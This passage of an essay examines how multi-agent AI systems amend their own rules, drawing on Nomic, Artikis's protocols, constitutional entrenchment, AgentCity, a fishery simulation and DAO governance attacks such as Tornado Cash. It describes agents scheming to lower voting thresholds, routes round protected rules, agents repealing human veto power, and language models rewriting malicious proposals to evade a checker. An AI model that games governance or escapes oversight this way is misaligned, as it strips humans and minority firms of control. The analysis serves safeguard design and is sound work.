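In Hart's terms, the majority had self-embracing power, meaning it could permanently give that power away. Continuing power covers everything except its own permanent reduction. If Nomic had given its majority only continuing power, Ana's plan would have failed on turn 11 or 12. The same restriction would also stop a majority from binding itself for good reasons, for example by adopting a two-thirds requirement that later majorities could not undo. Nomic's immutable rule that rule changes must never become completely impossible does not prevent Ana's takeover, because Ana can still change the rules.

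### Artikis's layers

A few decades after Nomic, *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) set out how software agents could change their rules while running. The design is for systems in which competing parties build the agents and nobody can inspect the agents' internal state. The ten firms fit this description well.

At the bottom, at level 0, is the object protocol, the rules for the agents' ordinary work. In the example, agents called subjects ask a chair for exclusive use of one shared resource, such as a processor. Core rules stay fixed, while three settings, which Artikis calls degrees of freedom, can change:

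- The chair may choose the next user by order of request, at random, by type of job, or by giving priority to agents without penalties.
- The limit on how many times in a row one agent may get the resource can be 3, 6 or 9.
- The user may run any type of job, or only the type named in its request.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rule sets. Three of them give priority to one type of job and then let the winner run another. Artikis treats these as inconsistent and gives no agent the power to propose them, which leaves 21.

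The agents choose from a fixed list of options, whereas in Polis they can write any sentence into the constitution. A program can check every option on a list before the system starts, but the list limits the agents to remedies the designer thought of.

The meta protocols are above the object protocol, and in this example they are votes. A level 1 vote changes the settings of the object protocol. Level 1 has a setting of its own, the majority it requires, which a level 2 vote can change. Level 2 has no settings, so nobody can modify it while the system runs. A designer could add more levels, but the top one would always be fixed.

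A subject starts a change by proposing a new rule set. The chair cannot make proposals, and nobody can make one while a vote at the relevant level is under way. Another subject must second the proposal, or it lapses. If nobody objects to a seconded proposal, it takes effect without a vote. If any subject objects, the agents debate it and vote. The chair runs the vote, and subjects under penalty for breaking a rule cannot take part.

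Artikis distinguishes power from permission. If an agent lacks the power to perform an act, the act has no effect. If it has the power but not permission, the act takes effect, but the agent may face a penalty. The two limits on proposals restrict only permission, so breaking them does not void a proposal.

One limit concerns distance from the present rules. The designer ranks the values of each setting with whole numbers and then measures how far apart two rule sets are. Artikis suggests ordinary straight-line distance as one option, but uses a weighted sum in the tests:

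d(p, q) = w₁|p₁ − q₁| + w₂|p₂ − q₂| + w₃|p₃ − q₃|

Here p and q are the two rule sets, written as ranks, and each w is the weight of a setting. An agent may propose a rule set only if d is no greater than a chosen limit. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and 1 and the limit is 3. A proposal that moves the first setting by one rank, the second by two and the third by one has a distance of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which exceeds the limit. The agents could still get there in two permitted steps, of distance 2 and then 3. The limit favours gradual change, as Artikis intended, but repeated small changes can add up to a large one. What the limit permits also depends heavily on the designer's ranking, since there is no natural distance between "at random" and "in order of request".

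The other limit concerns expected utility, an estimate of how well the whole system would perform, such as how quickly agents would get the resource. A proposal must reach a minimum score or at least beat the current rules. If the current rules fall below the minimum, agents that are allowed to propose something better have a duty to do so. Artikis's tests used simple hand-written formulas for the estimates. A real population would need a trusted way to produce them.

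Artikis wrote the specification in a formal language and checked some of its properties with a program called the Causal Calculator. When the rules allow only the type of job named in the request, no state of the system permits a user to run another type. No agent ever has a duty to make a proposal it is forbidden to make. When the chair validly declares a vote carried, the rules one level below always change. These results establish that the procedure works as specified, but not that it produces good rules. In some states the calculator found, the agents had just adopted a rule set so poor that they immediately had a duty to propose another.

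### A forbidden change that passes

Artikis also scripted a run with a chair and six subjects. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 have asked for the processor, in that order, and the chair must serve them in order of request. Subjects 3 and 5 would prefer a random choice, which would give them a better chance of going early. But a change to the resource rules needs 75% of the votes at level 1.

So subject 3 first proposes to lower that requirement to a simple majority. The level 2 vote, which also needs 75%, passes five to one. Subject 2 votes yes even though it is ahead of both schemers in the queue. If it had voted no, the proposal would have failed with four votes out of six, or 67%.

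Subject 5 then proposes random selection. It has the power to do so but not permission, because the expected utility of random selection is below both the minimum and the score of the current rules. Subject 5 loses its vote as a penalty, and the remaining subjects approve the change by three to two. This 60% majority is enough under the new requirement, though it would have failed under the old one. The chair then gives the processor to subject 3.

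The schemers lost one vote because of the safeguard against harmful changes, but they had enough votes without it. Under a stricter design, agents would have the power to propose only changes that met the utility limit, and the software would ignore any other proposal. Artikis is wary of relying on blocking alone, because it makes a system rigid, may discourage agents from joining and can fail if the blocking device is faulty. These worries seem weaker for rule changes than for everyday acts, because a bad rule binds everyone until someone repeals it. But a hard block would also stop good changes whenever the estimate was wrong.

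### Who sets the top level

The agents in the run could not change the 75% requirement at level 2, because Artikis had fixed it. If 75% turned out to be a bad choice, a third level could let them vote on it, but then someone would have to choose the requirement for that level. In *The Dilemma*, Suber describes the alternatives as self-application, where some rule can govern its own change, or infinite regress, where each rule of change needs another above it. A real system has finitely many levels, so if no rule applies to itself, the system's members cannot change the top one.

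Extra levels may also protect less than they seem to when the same agents vote at every level. If level 2 had required only a simple majority, any four of the six subjects could have abolished the 75% requirement and then passed whatever they wanted. Similarly, requiring two-thirds to lift the cap in Rule 12 gives little protection if half the agents plus one can amend that requirement.

In most agent systems, the owner has final authority over the rules, because whoever controls the server can replace the loader, the vote counter or the whole rulebook, regardless of what the agents have decided. Outside powers have also shaped how American states could change their constitutions. In 1911 Congress made New Mexico amend its constitution's amending clause as a condition of joining the Union.

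Hardware can make the top level of rules harder to change. An owner can put the vote-counting program in read-only storage, or use a chip that runs only programs carrying a particular digital signature. Even agents with full control of the software could not then change the program. But someone chose the program and someone holds the signing key, so hardware mostly prevents others from changing the owner's decision, and sometimes prevents the owner from changing it hastily.

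A top rule that no owner or machine enforces lasts only as long as people habitually follow it. In 1920, Iowa's voters overwhelmingly approved a constitutional convention, which the state constitution required the legislature to call. The legislature never called it, and neither the courts nor the voters punished anyone.

An agent follows whatever rulebook its software loads, so the habits that matter here are mainly those of the people who run the agents. Each of the ten firms could choose whether to load the new Rule 30. If seven firms load it and three keep the old one, a change with 55 votes is valid for some agents and void for others. Another vote would not settle this, because the firms disagree about how many votes it takes to win. If one company runs the server that allocates computing, the version installed there will determine how much each agent can use.

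## Which rules agents may not amend

The company that runs the ten firms' server can choose which rules the agents may not amend. If it locks every rule, the agents can't fix one that works badly, but if it locks none, a majority can remove the rules that protect the minority. As a compromise, Nomic and Artikis's protocols both make some rules much harder to amend than others.

### What belongs in the top tier

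One way to sort rules is by whether the agents could still undo a bad change to them. If they set the cap in Rule 12 too high, some firms run short, their agents complain, and the next vote can lower it. But if a majority decides that only the five largest firms' agents may vote, the agents with the most reason to reverse that decision can no longer vote.

By this test, the definition of a voter, the amendment rule, the human veto and the log all belong in the top tier. A majority that controls the amendment rule can pass what it wants and then raise the number of votes needed for repeal. Without the veto, humans can't stop the next bad change. Without the log, nobody can prove what the old rule was or who voted to replace it.

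Protections for minorities belong among the rules agents may not amend for another reason. The group could vote to restore them, but the majority that removed them probably benefits from their absence. The political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt argue in *When Should the Majority Rule?* that democracies must put some matters beyond the reach of majorities, because a temporary majority could otherwise take away basic rights or eliminate its opponents as a political force.

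The SimDemopolis simulations included a literal version of that danger. Pitt and Ober (2018), in *Democracy by Design*, built SimDemopolis from Ober's theory of basic democracy, in which a community that wants to avoid tyranny first agrees on rules for participation, legislation and entrenchment. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Constitutional Choice*, describe a variant called MalDemopolis. Every agent wants to avoid tyranny, but each is either type A or type B, and the two types have opposing preferences. The agents first play a game over benefits that suit only part of the group, then a game of elimination. They can amend the rule on who counts as a citizen.

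| Population | Type A wins, quorum 0.6 | Type A wins, quorum 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 A, 50 B | 51% | 52% |
| 51 A, 49 B | 90% | 95% |

With equal numbers, each type wins about half the time. Replacing one B with an A makes type A almost certain to win. The higher quorum did not protect the minority, and the five-point difference between the quorums may be due to chance, since the lecture does not give the number of runs.

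These agents were simple programs with fixed and opposed preferences, so the figures do not predict how language models would vote. But they illustrate how a small lead can be decisive once membership is at stake. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that a group should keep decisions about sharing benefits separate from decisions about citizenship.

The firms behind the hundred agents are the ones to protect. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) point out in *Self-governing systems* that automatic termination would not affect an AI as it would a person. But a firm whose agents lose their membership also loses its computing. They also warn that letting AI systems help decide who is a citizen might be inherently unsafe, which is a good reason for the ten firms to decide among themselves who votes.

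Another SimDemopolis experiment gives a reason to lock the human veto. Citizens delegate power to a representative, who either respects the terms or violates them. The citizens then choose whether to revoke the power. Each cell lists the representative's payoff first and the citizens' second.

| | Citizens revoke | Citizens don't revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Representative violates the terms | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
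| Representative respects the terms | −3, −3 | 1, 2 |

If the representative violates the terms, the citizens do better by revoking, and the representative gets 0. If it respects the terms, they do better by not revoking, and it gets 1. A representative that thinks ahead will therefore respect the terms. But if it can first repeal the citizens' power to revoke, it gets 5 by violating the terms. The agents are in the representative's position, and the firms' veto plays the same role as the citizens' power to revoke.

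### Placing Rule 12

Rule 30 now requires 67 votes for every change. With tiers, it would instead state which procedure applies to which rules. One possible arrangement for the hundred agents is:

| Tier | Rules | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Who may vote, Rule 30 itself, the human veto, the log, each firm's guaranteed share of the budget | All ten firms together, outside the agents' vote |
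| Protected | Penalties for exceeding the cap, the procedure for disputes | 67 agents, with the approval of a human panel |
| Ordinary | The size of the cap in Rule 12, the order of jobs, message formats | 51 agents |

Locking only the requirement to cap each agent's share of the daily budget would achieve little. If the cap is 2%, 50 agents can together use the whole budget.

It would be better to lock the purpose of the cap, which is to leave something for every firm. The locked tier could set aside half of each day's budget and divide it equally among the firms, so that each of the ten can always draw 5%. Rule 12 would then govern only the other half and could safely go in the ordinary tier, because even a foolish cap could not leave a firm with nothing. Some reserved computing would go to waste on days when a firm had little work.

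The wording of the guarantee matters because it will be hard to change. A promise of 5% to every firm would use the entire budget at twenty firms and would be impossible to keep with twenty-one. A promise to divide half the budget equally could be kept however many firms joined.

### Constitutions with unamendable parts

Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, by two-thirds majorities in both chambers. However, Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. It protects these principles rather than the exact wording of the articles, so judges have to decide whether a given amendment violates them.

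India's constitution does not list unamendable provisions, but in 1973 its Supreme Court ruled in the Kesavananda Bharati case, by seven votes to six, that Parliament may amend any article but may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Judges decide case by case what that includes. Three years later, Parliament amended the amending article itself to say that its power had no limits and that courts could not review its amendments. The court struck down those clauses in 1980, reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

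The Indian approach can catch an attack that nobody foresaw when writing the constitution, but nobody knows in advance exactly what is off limits. That would be awkward for agents, because a program that screens proposals before a vote needs a list. The German approach provides one, but a program can check whether every firm receives its share far more easily than whether an amendment respects a principle such as fairness. A rulebook for agents should therefore state its locked rules as measurable guarantees where possible and name a human to judge the rest.

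The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai defends both kinds of limit in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He distinguishes the people's power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which they delegate to bodies such as a parliament. He argues that these bodies hold the amending power in trust, so they may not use it to destroy the constitution that grants it.

The democratic objection is that unamendable rules let one generation bind all later ones, and that unelected judges enforce them. Roznai replies that the limits bind only those to whom the people have delegated the power to amend. The people can still make a new constitution, and the limits prevent those in office from taking that power for themselves. This reply is weaker if the people can in practice act only through the institutions that the limits restrict, because a right to make a new constitution is of little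 use if exercising it takes a revolution.

Roznai's argument fits agents better than parliaments, because agents really are delegates and the ten firms can meet and replace the whole rulebook without a revolution. Locking a rule so that agents can't amend it doesn't limit the firms' right to govern themselves. But a locked rule can still limit self-government among the firms. If changing it requires all ten firms to agree, a single firm can keep a bad rule in place, and a firm that joins later must accept terms it had no part in setting.

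### Three ways round a protected rule

The simplest way around a protected rule is to repeal the protection first and the rule second. Hungary's parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. A clause added in 1995 required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution, which would normally force a government to negotiate with the opposition. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 263 of the 386 seats, more than the 258 needed for two-thirds but fewer than the 309 needed for four-fifths. But the four-fifths clause was not itself protected, so the new majority removed it by a two-thirds vote that July. In April 2011 it adopted a new constitution with 262 votes.

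Pitt and Mertzani's lecture includes a mock law with the same flaw. It lets a minister make regulations, but these may not raise taxes, apply retroactively or create certain crimes. A final clause allows the regulations to do anything an act of parliament could do, including modifying the law itself. The minister could therefore delete the three prohibitions and then do what they had prohibited.

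A clause that protects other rules from amendment should also protect itself. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not name itself among the things it protects, though German lawyers generally treat it as protected, and Roznai argues that courts should read all such clauses this way. Software can't be relied on to enforce a protection that is only implied. If the vote counter rejects changes to any rule on a list, the list must also include itself.

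Agents can also get around a protected rule by redefining a term it uses. If one of the ten firms registers a subsidiary, and an ordinary vote accepts it as an eleventh firm, the reserved half of the budget splits into eleven shares, each about 4.5% of the budget. The firm with the subsidiary collects two of them, although the wording of the guarantee has not changed. Polis has a similar weakness because only recently active agents count towards its majority. If its members cut the limit from 14 days to one, an agent that had no work the previous day would lose its vote, although the majority requirement would stay the same. Protecting a rule therefore requires protecting the definitions it relies on, including those that look like technical settings.

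A protected rule can also lose its enforcement while its wording and definitions stay the same. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), a simulation of AI-governed states, gives one of its societies a minimal charter that requires respect for basic civil rights but marks the requirement as "weakly enforced". The system notes violations, but they rarely have immediate consequences. The researchers designed the charter this way as a baseline, so the agents did not disable the rule themselves.

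Agents could produce the same result with an ordinary vote. If the program that records votes competes with other jobs for computing time, agents can vote to give it the lowest priority, and the log will fall behind even though no one has amended the rule that requires it. To prevent this, the locked tier has to include the resources that enforcement needs, such as reserved computing time for the log. The locked rules also have to be enforceable. In *Internal vs. External*, agents voted in a rule to "promote fairness and equitable resource sharing". That rule is too vague to enforce, so locking it would do little more than preserve its wording.

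### AgentCity's three tiers

The most detailed of these designs locks much more than the arrangement for the hundred agents does. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe an economy of agents with different owners. Its rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written. There are three tiers:

- **Foundational contracts** define the economy's purpose and hard limits, identify each agent and name the human responsible for it. Humans write them, and only humans can change them.
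- **Meta-contracts** set the procedures for making rules, carrying out work and judging misconduct. Humans write these too, and agents can't amend them.
- **Operational contracts** are the agents' own work. Each one divides a job into tasks and sets their budgets, deadlines and quality standards.

An operational contract goes through six stages:

1. An agent proposes a way to divide the work, and at least five agents must sponsor the proposal.
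2. A system agent publishes performance data. The agents take a straw poll and then debate for up to three rounds, speaking in random order. Minority options stay on the ballot.
3. At least 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Each has one vote and ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes.
4. A program checks that the plan stays within budget, needs only skills that are available, respects the separation of powers and puts the tasks in a workable order.
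5. A system agent enters the approved terms in a standard template.
6. Another check compares the finished contract with the approved proposal, setting by setting, and rejects any mismatch.

If a task is still too big for one agent, the process starts again for that task. With a hundred agents, 60 must vote, and 31 of them can settle a choice between two options.

Ruan and Zhang write that the fourth stage makes unconstitutional legislation impossible. This holds only for limits that someone has turned into a test, and a test can fail to achieve its purpose. AgentCity also has a fairness test, meant to stop one agent from taking most of the tasks. The test uses the sum of the squares of the agents' shares to calculate a score, which ranges from 0 if one agent does everything to 1,000 if the work is spread evenly, and must be at least 600. But the test ignores who owns the agents, so one firm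 could take all the work and still pass. In a group of one hundred agents, if three agents owned by the same firm each took a third of the tasks, the score would be about 673.

The override panel, a group of human adjudicators, has authority over the agents. It can freeze and unfreeze work, order penalties against the agents' owners, and amend the constitution. At least five members must take part in a decision, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Members cannot judge cases involving their own agents, and the panel can fine a member by a two-thirds vote. A handful of people can therefore amend the foundational tier, which the agents cannot change. Ruan and Zhang concede that no defence remains if those people are compromised and most of the agents are acting in bad faith.

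AgentCity also shows a drawback of locking numbers. Humans set the fees and the size of the bonus that agents earn for a good reputation. In Ruan and Zhang's worked example of a mature economy, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out about $98,700, mostly in bonuses. Halving the bonus rate would roughly balance the books, but the agents can't change it. There is good reason to keep agents from setting their own bonuses, but humans could set an affordable range and let the agents vote within it. The agents could then correct small errors without a meeting of the panel.

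The agents have no say over procedure. In Ostrom's terms, they make collective choices but not constitutional ones. Ruan and Zhang accept that their claim of self-government covers tasks and not institutional reform. They mention an extension in which agents could also legislate on procedure, but the appendix section they cite for it is about an insurance pool.

The April 2026 version of the paper reports results only from pilot studies with five agents, which checked whether the set-up worked. The main experiment, which was still running, puts 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the full design. None of the four has procedural contracts that agents can amend, so even a clear success would not show whether locking that tier helps.

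### A verifier for buildings

Ghoroghi's July 2026 proposal for agents in buildings places a verifier between the agents' decisions and the equipment they control. The verifier uses a digital twin, a computer model of the building updated with sensor readings. The verifier enforces both the entrenched upper tier of rules and a lower tier that covers tariffs, comfortable temperature ranges, access rights and similar matters.

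Suppose the agents for a building's owner and most of its tenants vote to turn off the heating at night. The verifier runs the command on its model and finds that the top floor would fall below a minimum temperature set in the upper tier of rules, so it blocks the command before it reaches the boiler. Unlike a fine, which deters only agents that care about losing money, blocking the command works whatever the agents want.

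This largely prevents agents from using the third way around a protected rule, as long as the verifier keeps running. But the model can be wrong. Sensors drift, and the twin may miscalculate how fast a room loses heat. The verifier may then block a harmless command or allow a dangerous one. Ghoroghi therefore wants the verifier to state its margin of error, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Who should audit it remains an open question. Physical checks also can't enforce some of the most important rules, such as those on voting, because no sensor can detect whether the right agents voted.

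The ten firms could build a simpler version that only has to count computing time, without predicting temperatures. The program that hands out computing time already controls the agents' access to the budget, so it could refuse any request that would cut into another firm's guaranteed share.

Ghoroghi borrows an idea about when to choose the rules for each tier, but does not work out which rules belong in which. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on higher-order rules if they don't know what position they will be in later. On that reasoning, the ten firms should agree on the locked tier before their agents start work. After a year of usage records, each firm will know whether an equal guarantee helps or hurts it, and the heavy users will have a reason to refuse. But the start is also when the firms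 will know least about which rules they need, so it makes sense to lock only a few.

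## Proposing a change and testing it before the vote

The size of the cap in Rule 12 is in the ordinary tier, so an agent that keeps hitting it can try to change it. Before the hundred agents vote, someone has to decide whether the proposal deserves their attention and find out what it would do. The agents then need enough information to judge it. Recent experiments and several thefts from blockchain organisations suggest that the result of a vote depends heavily on this preparation.

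### Who may propose

Polis lets any agent propose a change. If each of the hundred agents made one proposal a day and every agent read them all, there would be 10,000 readings a day, all using the computing budget that Rule 12 protects. Artikis's protocols require a second agent's support, and AgentCity requires five sponsors, but a firm with thirty agents could meet either requirement with its own agents. The ten firms could instead require sponsors from at least three firms. A firm with an unusual problem might then find no support, so each firm could also be allowed one proposal a month without sponsors.

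A member of a DAO usually needs a minimum number of tokens to make a proposal, and some DAOs also have a committee vet proposals (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, 2024). Many DAOs hold a discussion or a trial vote before the final vote, but often only by custom. The final vote may be the only step that the software requires.

A minimum holding is also easy to evade if nobody rechecks it. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in the DAO Indexed Finance, proposed a change that would hand over its funds, voted for it and sold the tokens before voting closed. The sale took the attacker below the minimum, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal. Nobody did, and it failed only narrowly. Software could recount each proposal's sponsors when voting closes and drop any proposal that no longer has enough.

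### Five agents write laws for a fishery

The most detailed evidence on testing proposals comes from the simulated fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm. Five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100, so a full lake can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, from its catch or savings, and starves if it falls short.

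Rehm compared communities that could pass laws with communities that could only talk. A community counted as surviving if it completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Agents removed by law did not count as starved.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents' needs | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
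| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortage if the agents save it. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone cannot feed all five.

The experiment used eight models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral. Every community consisted of five copies of one model, and each model played five times in each condition, so each percentage covers 40 runs. Under abundance, the number of surviving communities rose from 21 to 30. Alone, this gain has a p-value of 0.035, which would usually count as significant. But it was one of six comparisons, and after correcting for all six the p-value is 0.211, so the gain could easily be chance.

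Each agent can propose one law a round, written in Python. The software tests it with a dry run on a copy of the fishery. It rejects laws that, for example, create fish from nothing or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve. The author gets up to two attempts to fix the error. Valid laws go on the ballot with the author's name, a one-sentence summary written by the same model and a list of what changed in the dry run. Voters do not see the code. A majority enacts the law, which then runs every round until the agents repeal it.

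Across the three settings, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531 of them.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removing an agent, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removing an agent, with no removal in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Removal matters because 28 fish a round can feed four agents. Rehm concludes that communities failed under fatal scarcity because they voted down the laws that could have saved them. Poor drafting probably contributed too. Of the 118 proposals in that setting whose preview named victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents, often including the proposer. A badly depleted lake might have required cuts that deep, but unsurprisingly, only one of the 91 passed.

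Two changes to the set-up each raised survival under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let the models reason at length before acting, and all eleven communities that survived reduced their membership. The second gave the community a reserve of 100 fish, and ten of the eleven communities that survived kept all five agents. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, survival was 15%, which was not reliably better than under majority voting.

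The dry run was also how authors learned whom their removal laws would remove, because almost all of these laws described a condition, such as a low catch, and named nobody. In the runs under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when the dry run named only other agents, but 19% when it named the author.

### The same law with and without a visible victim

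The dry run does not show a removal that depends on something that has not happened yet. To test whether this explains why such laws pass more often, Rehm took a law that one community had adopted. When the fish stock falls to a set level, the law limits catches and removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7.

In one version, that level was just above the current stock, so the removal was immediate and the preview showed which agent would be removed. In another, the level was 10, well below the current stock, so the preview was empty. Each version also had a harmless counterpart that protected the struggling agent. Voters from all eight models cast 2,382 usable ballots.

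| When the law acts | Approval if it removes the agent | Approval if it protects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Now, with the agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Only if the stock falls to 10, with nobody named | 54.7% | 63.0% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of the preview, because the two removal laws have different consequences. The law that names a victim certainly removes an agent today, while the law with a hidden removal may never remove anybody, so a voter can reasonably object to it less. Across all the experiments, communities adopted 66 laws with a hidden removal, and only 24 were followed by an actual removal, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim.

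A follow-up made a cleaner comparison by keeping the law the same and changing only the preview. Voters approved the delayed removal 55.0% of the time when the ballot named nobody, and 33.0% of the time when it truthfully stated which agent the law would remove if the stock fell to 10. Nearly all of that drop came from voters who were named. Their approval fell from 53.8% to 15.3%, while approval among voters who saw another agent's name fell from 56.1% to 50.6%.

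Showing voters the full source code did not solve the problem. Of the voters who saw the code instead of the summary, 4.2% approved the immediate removal and 35.4% approved the delayed one, compared with 12.3% and 74.3% of those who saw the summary. The gap between the two versions was smaller in percentage points among voters who saw the code, but they also approved far fewer of the harmless laws. When explaining their votes on the delayed version, 80% of those who saw the code mentioned the removal, as did 67% of those who saw the summary. They understood that the law could remove someone but did not work out whom, although the ballot included each agent's catch and savings.

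### Previews of what has not happened yet

A preview has to cover a law's future and conditional effects as well as its immediate ones. Rehm reports a law that passed five to nothing after a dry run in which all five agents stayed in the game. One line of the law recalculated every agent's membership each round, and two rounds later four agents were out of the game. Another law topped up poor agents' accounts but did not deduct the money from the treasury. No agent was poor during the dry run, so the faulty line never ran. Whenever the law later called for a payment, the software cancelled it.

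Both faults would have appeared if the software had tried the laws under other conditions. A program can vary the stock, catches and savings until each condition in a law has been true at least once, and list who is affected each time. It can also list every power the law uses, such as removing members, including powers that no test triggers. Both checks are harder for rules written in ordinary language, because a model has to interpret them and may miss a condition.

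Suppose an agent proposes suspending anyone who exceeds the cap in Rule 12 three times in a month. The proposal would have no effect on the day of the vote, but testing it on last month's records might show that it would have suspended twelve agents, nine of them from one firm. Voters should see that list before they decide.

If a proposal names the agents who would lose from it, they will probably vote no, and in the fishery some communities died after rejecting removals. But leaving out the names would get laws passed by hiding from voters what they could lose. It is more honest to agree on such rules before the agents start work, when nobody knows whom the rules will hurt.

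### Testing whether a change improves anything

A dry run can show what a rule does without showing that it does any good. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks private information in documents according to written rules and accepts a change to those rules only if it raises a score. One rule it learned for legal documents is to mark "22 August 2003" but not "on a day in June".

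One agent applies the current rules to eight documents. Another studies its mistakes and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and two more agents write the additions and edits. The first agent then applies the new rules to the same eight documents. The system keeps the change if the score rises, and otherwise tries again a few times before giving up. From time to time, it also scores the whole rulebook on 16 separate documents and keeps the best version so far.

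The test for each change is weak because it uses the same eight documents whose mistakes the agents wrote the change to fix. A rule that suits only those documents can pass. The 16 held-out documents, which the agents do not use for writing rules, are used only to choose which version of the whole rulebook survives, so a bad rule can stay if the other rules make up for it. A stricter procedure would accept an amendment only if it improved results on cases its author had never seen.

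With the largest model tested, the rules scored 67.3 out of 100 on legal documents, against 50.1 for the better of two methods that rewrite the instructions freely. The score, called F1, falls if the agent misses private passages or marks harmless ones. On medical documents, the scores were 26.7 and 20.6. But in later runs, the same method scored only about 16 on medical documents, below both rivals. Such swings are expected because the final test used only 16 documents. A population that tests its amendments on so few cases will often adopt changes that scored well by chance.

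Thareja and colleagues warn that the score may not measure what people care about, and that a new rule can break cases that the old rules handled well. If the ten firms scored amendments by total jobs finished, a change that starved one firm to speed up the other nine could pass. The firms' test should therefore report each firm's results separately and include jobs that the current rules already handle well.

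Even a fair test can mislead if conditions change afterwards, as they did for the evolved rule that still required players to contribute ten tokens when contributing was no longer worthwhile. Sometimes the amendment itself changes the conditions. Suppose agents propose that anyone may borrow whatever computing time others have not used by noon. When tested on last month's records, the rule lets agents finish many more jobs, because thirty agents did nothing in the morning. Once the rule takes effect, those thirty start work early to avoid losing their allowance, leaving nothing to borrow. Replaying old records cannot reveal this, because the agents in the records were responding to the old rule. Letting live agents work under the new rule for a few days on a copy of the system might reveal it.

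### When the code does something else

None of these tests help if the rule that takes effect differs from the one voters approved. Tornado Cash is a DAO-governed service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes payments to hide where they came from. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that was supposed to penalise cheating participants, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. The attacker presented it as a repeat of an upgrade that members had already passed, but had added an extra function.

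The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) describes how the attacker used the function after the proposal passed on 20 May. The function deleted the approved code, which let the attacker put different code at the same blockchain address. The new code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, enough to control every later decision. The attacker then withdrew tokens that members had locked up to vote. Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million.

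The attacker soon proposed giving control back. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The attacker could have outvoted all the members, so the unanimous vote did not mean they had regained their power.

Software can prevent such a replacement by comparing the code it is about to run with the code that was on the ballot. When voting opens, it computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. It computes the hash again just before the change takes effect and stops if the two hashes differ. The check must also cover every program the code relies on, or an attacker can replace one of those instead.

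A matching hash proves only that the code is the same, and the description may have been false from the start. In the DAO Fei, a proposal described a routine token exchange, but its code gave someone else control of the system. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found this case in a scan of 10,190 proposals that DAOs had carried out. They confirmed 544 mismatches between description and code, of which 69 were malicious and 475 careless. One proposal that passed transferred 90 ether and had only the letter "a" as its description.

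The true number is probably higher. In a separate sample of 3,864 proposals, two experts working for Cai and colleagues judged 893 to be mismatched. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* that only 34% of the proposals they examined gave any description of what the code would do, and fewer than a third of those descriptions were complete.

Agents make careless mistakes of this kind too. One law in the fishery was described as a "fair lottery" to decide who would stay, but its code sorted agents by how long they had been in the game. It passed three votes to two, and the voters had seen only a summary and the names of the four agents it would remove.

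To find mismatches before a vote, Cai and colleagues run each proposal through the whole process on a copy of the blockchain and list everything it does. A language model then looks for the passage in the description that justifies each action. On 144 human-labelled proposals, GPT-4o caught 47% of mismatches when asked only whether the code did anything the description left out, and 83% when it had to find a passage for each action. The researchers then required the description of any risky action, such as a transfer of funds, to give an exact amount, address or operation. The model then caught every mismatch, though about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

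Suppose a proposal to raise the cap in Rule 12 from 2% to 3% also contains a line that exempts one firm's agents. The checker would find a passage that justifies the new cap but none that justifies the exemption. The preview must also come from software the proposer does not control. On Tally, a website where DAO members follow proposals and vote, the proposer supplies the preview.

A determined attacker can still get past the checker. Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite malicious descriptions to evade it. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the attacker knew the general method, and about 30% when it had the exact instructions. The checker is therefore better suited to choosing which proposals a person should read than to approving them by itself.

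### Arguments and votes for one's own proposal

The wording of a ballot can decide the result even when everything on it is accurate. In another part of the fishery study, Rehm had agents vote on a fixed law that removed one named agent, and varied a short note at the top of the voters' instructions. Under fatal scarcity, 34% approved their own removal when there was no note. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and one telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The note praising sacrifice also promised that it would be rewarded, so it changed more than the tone.

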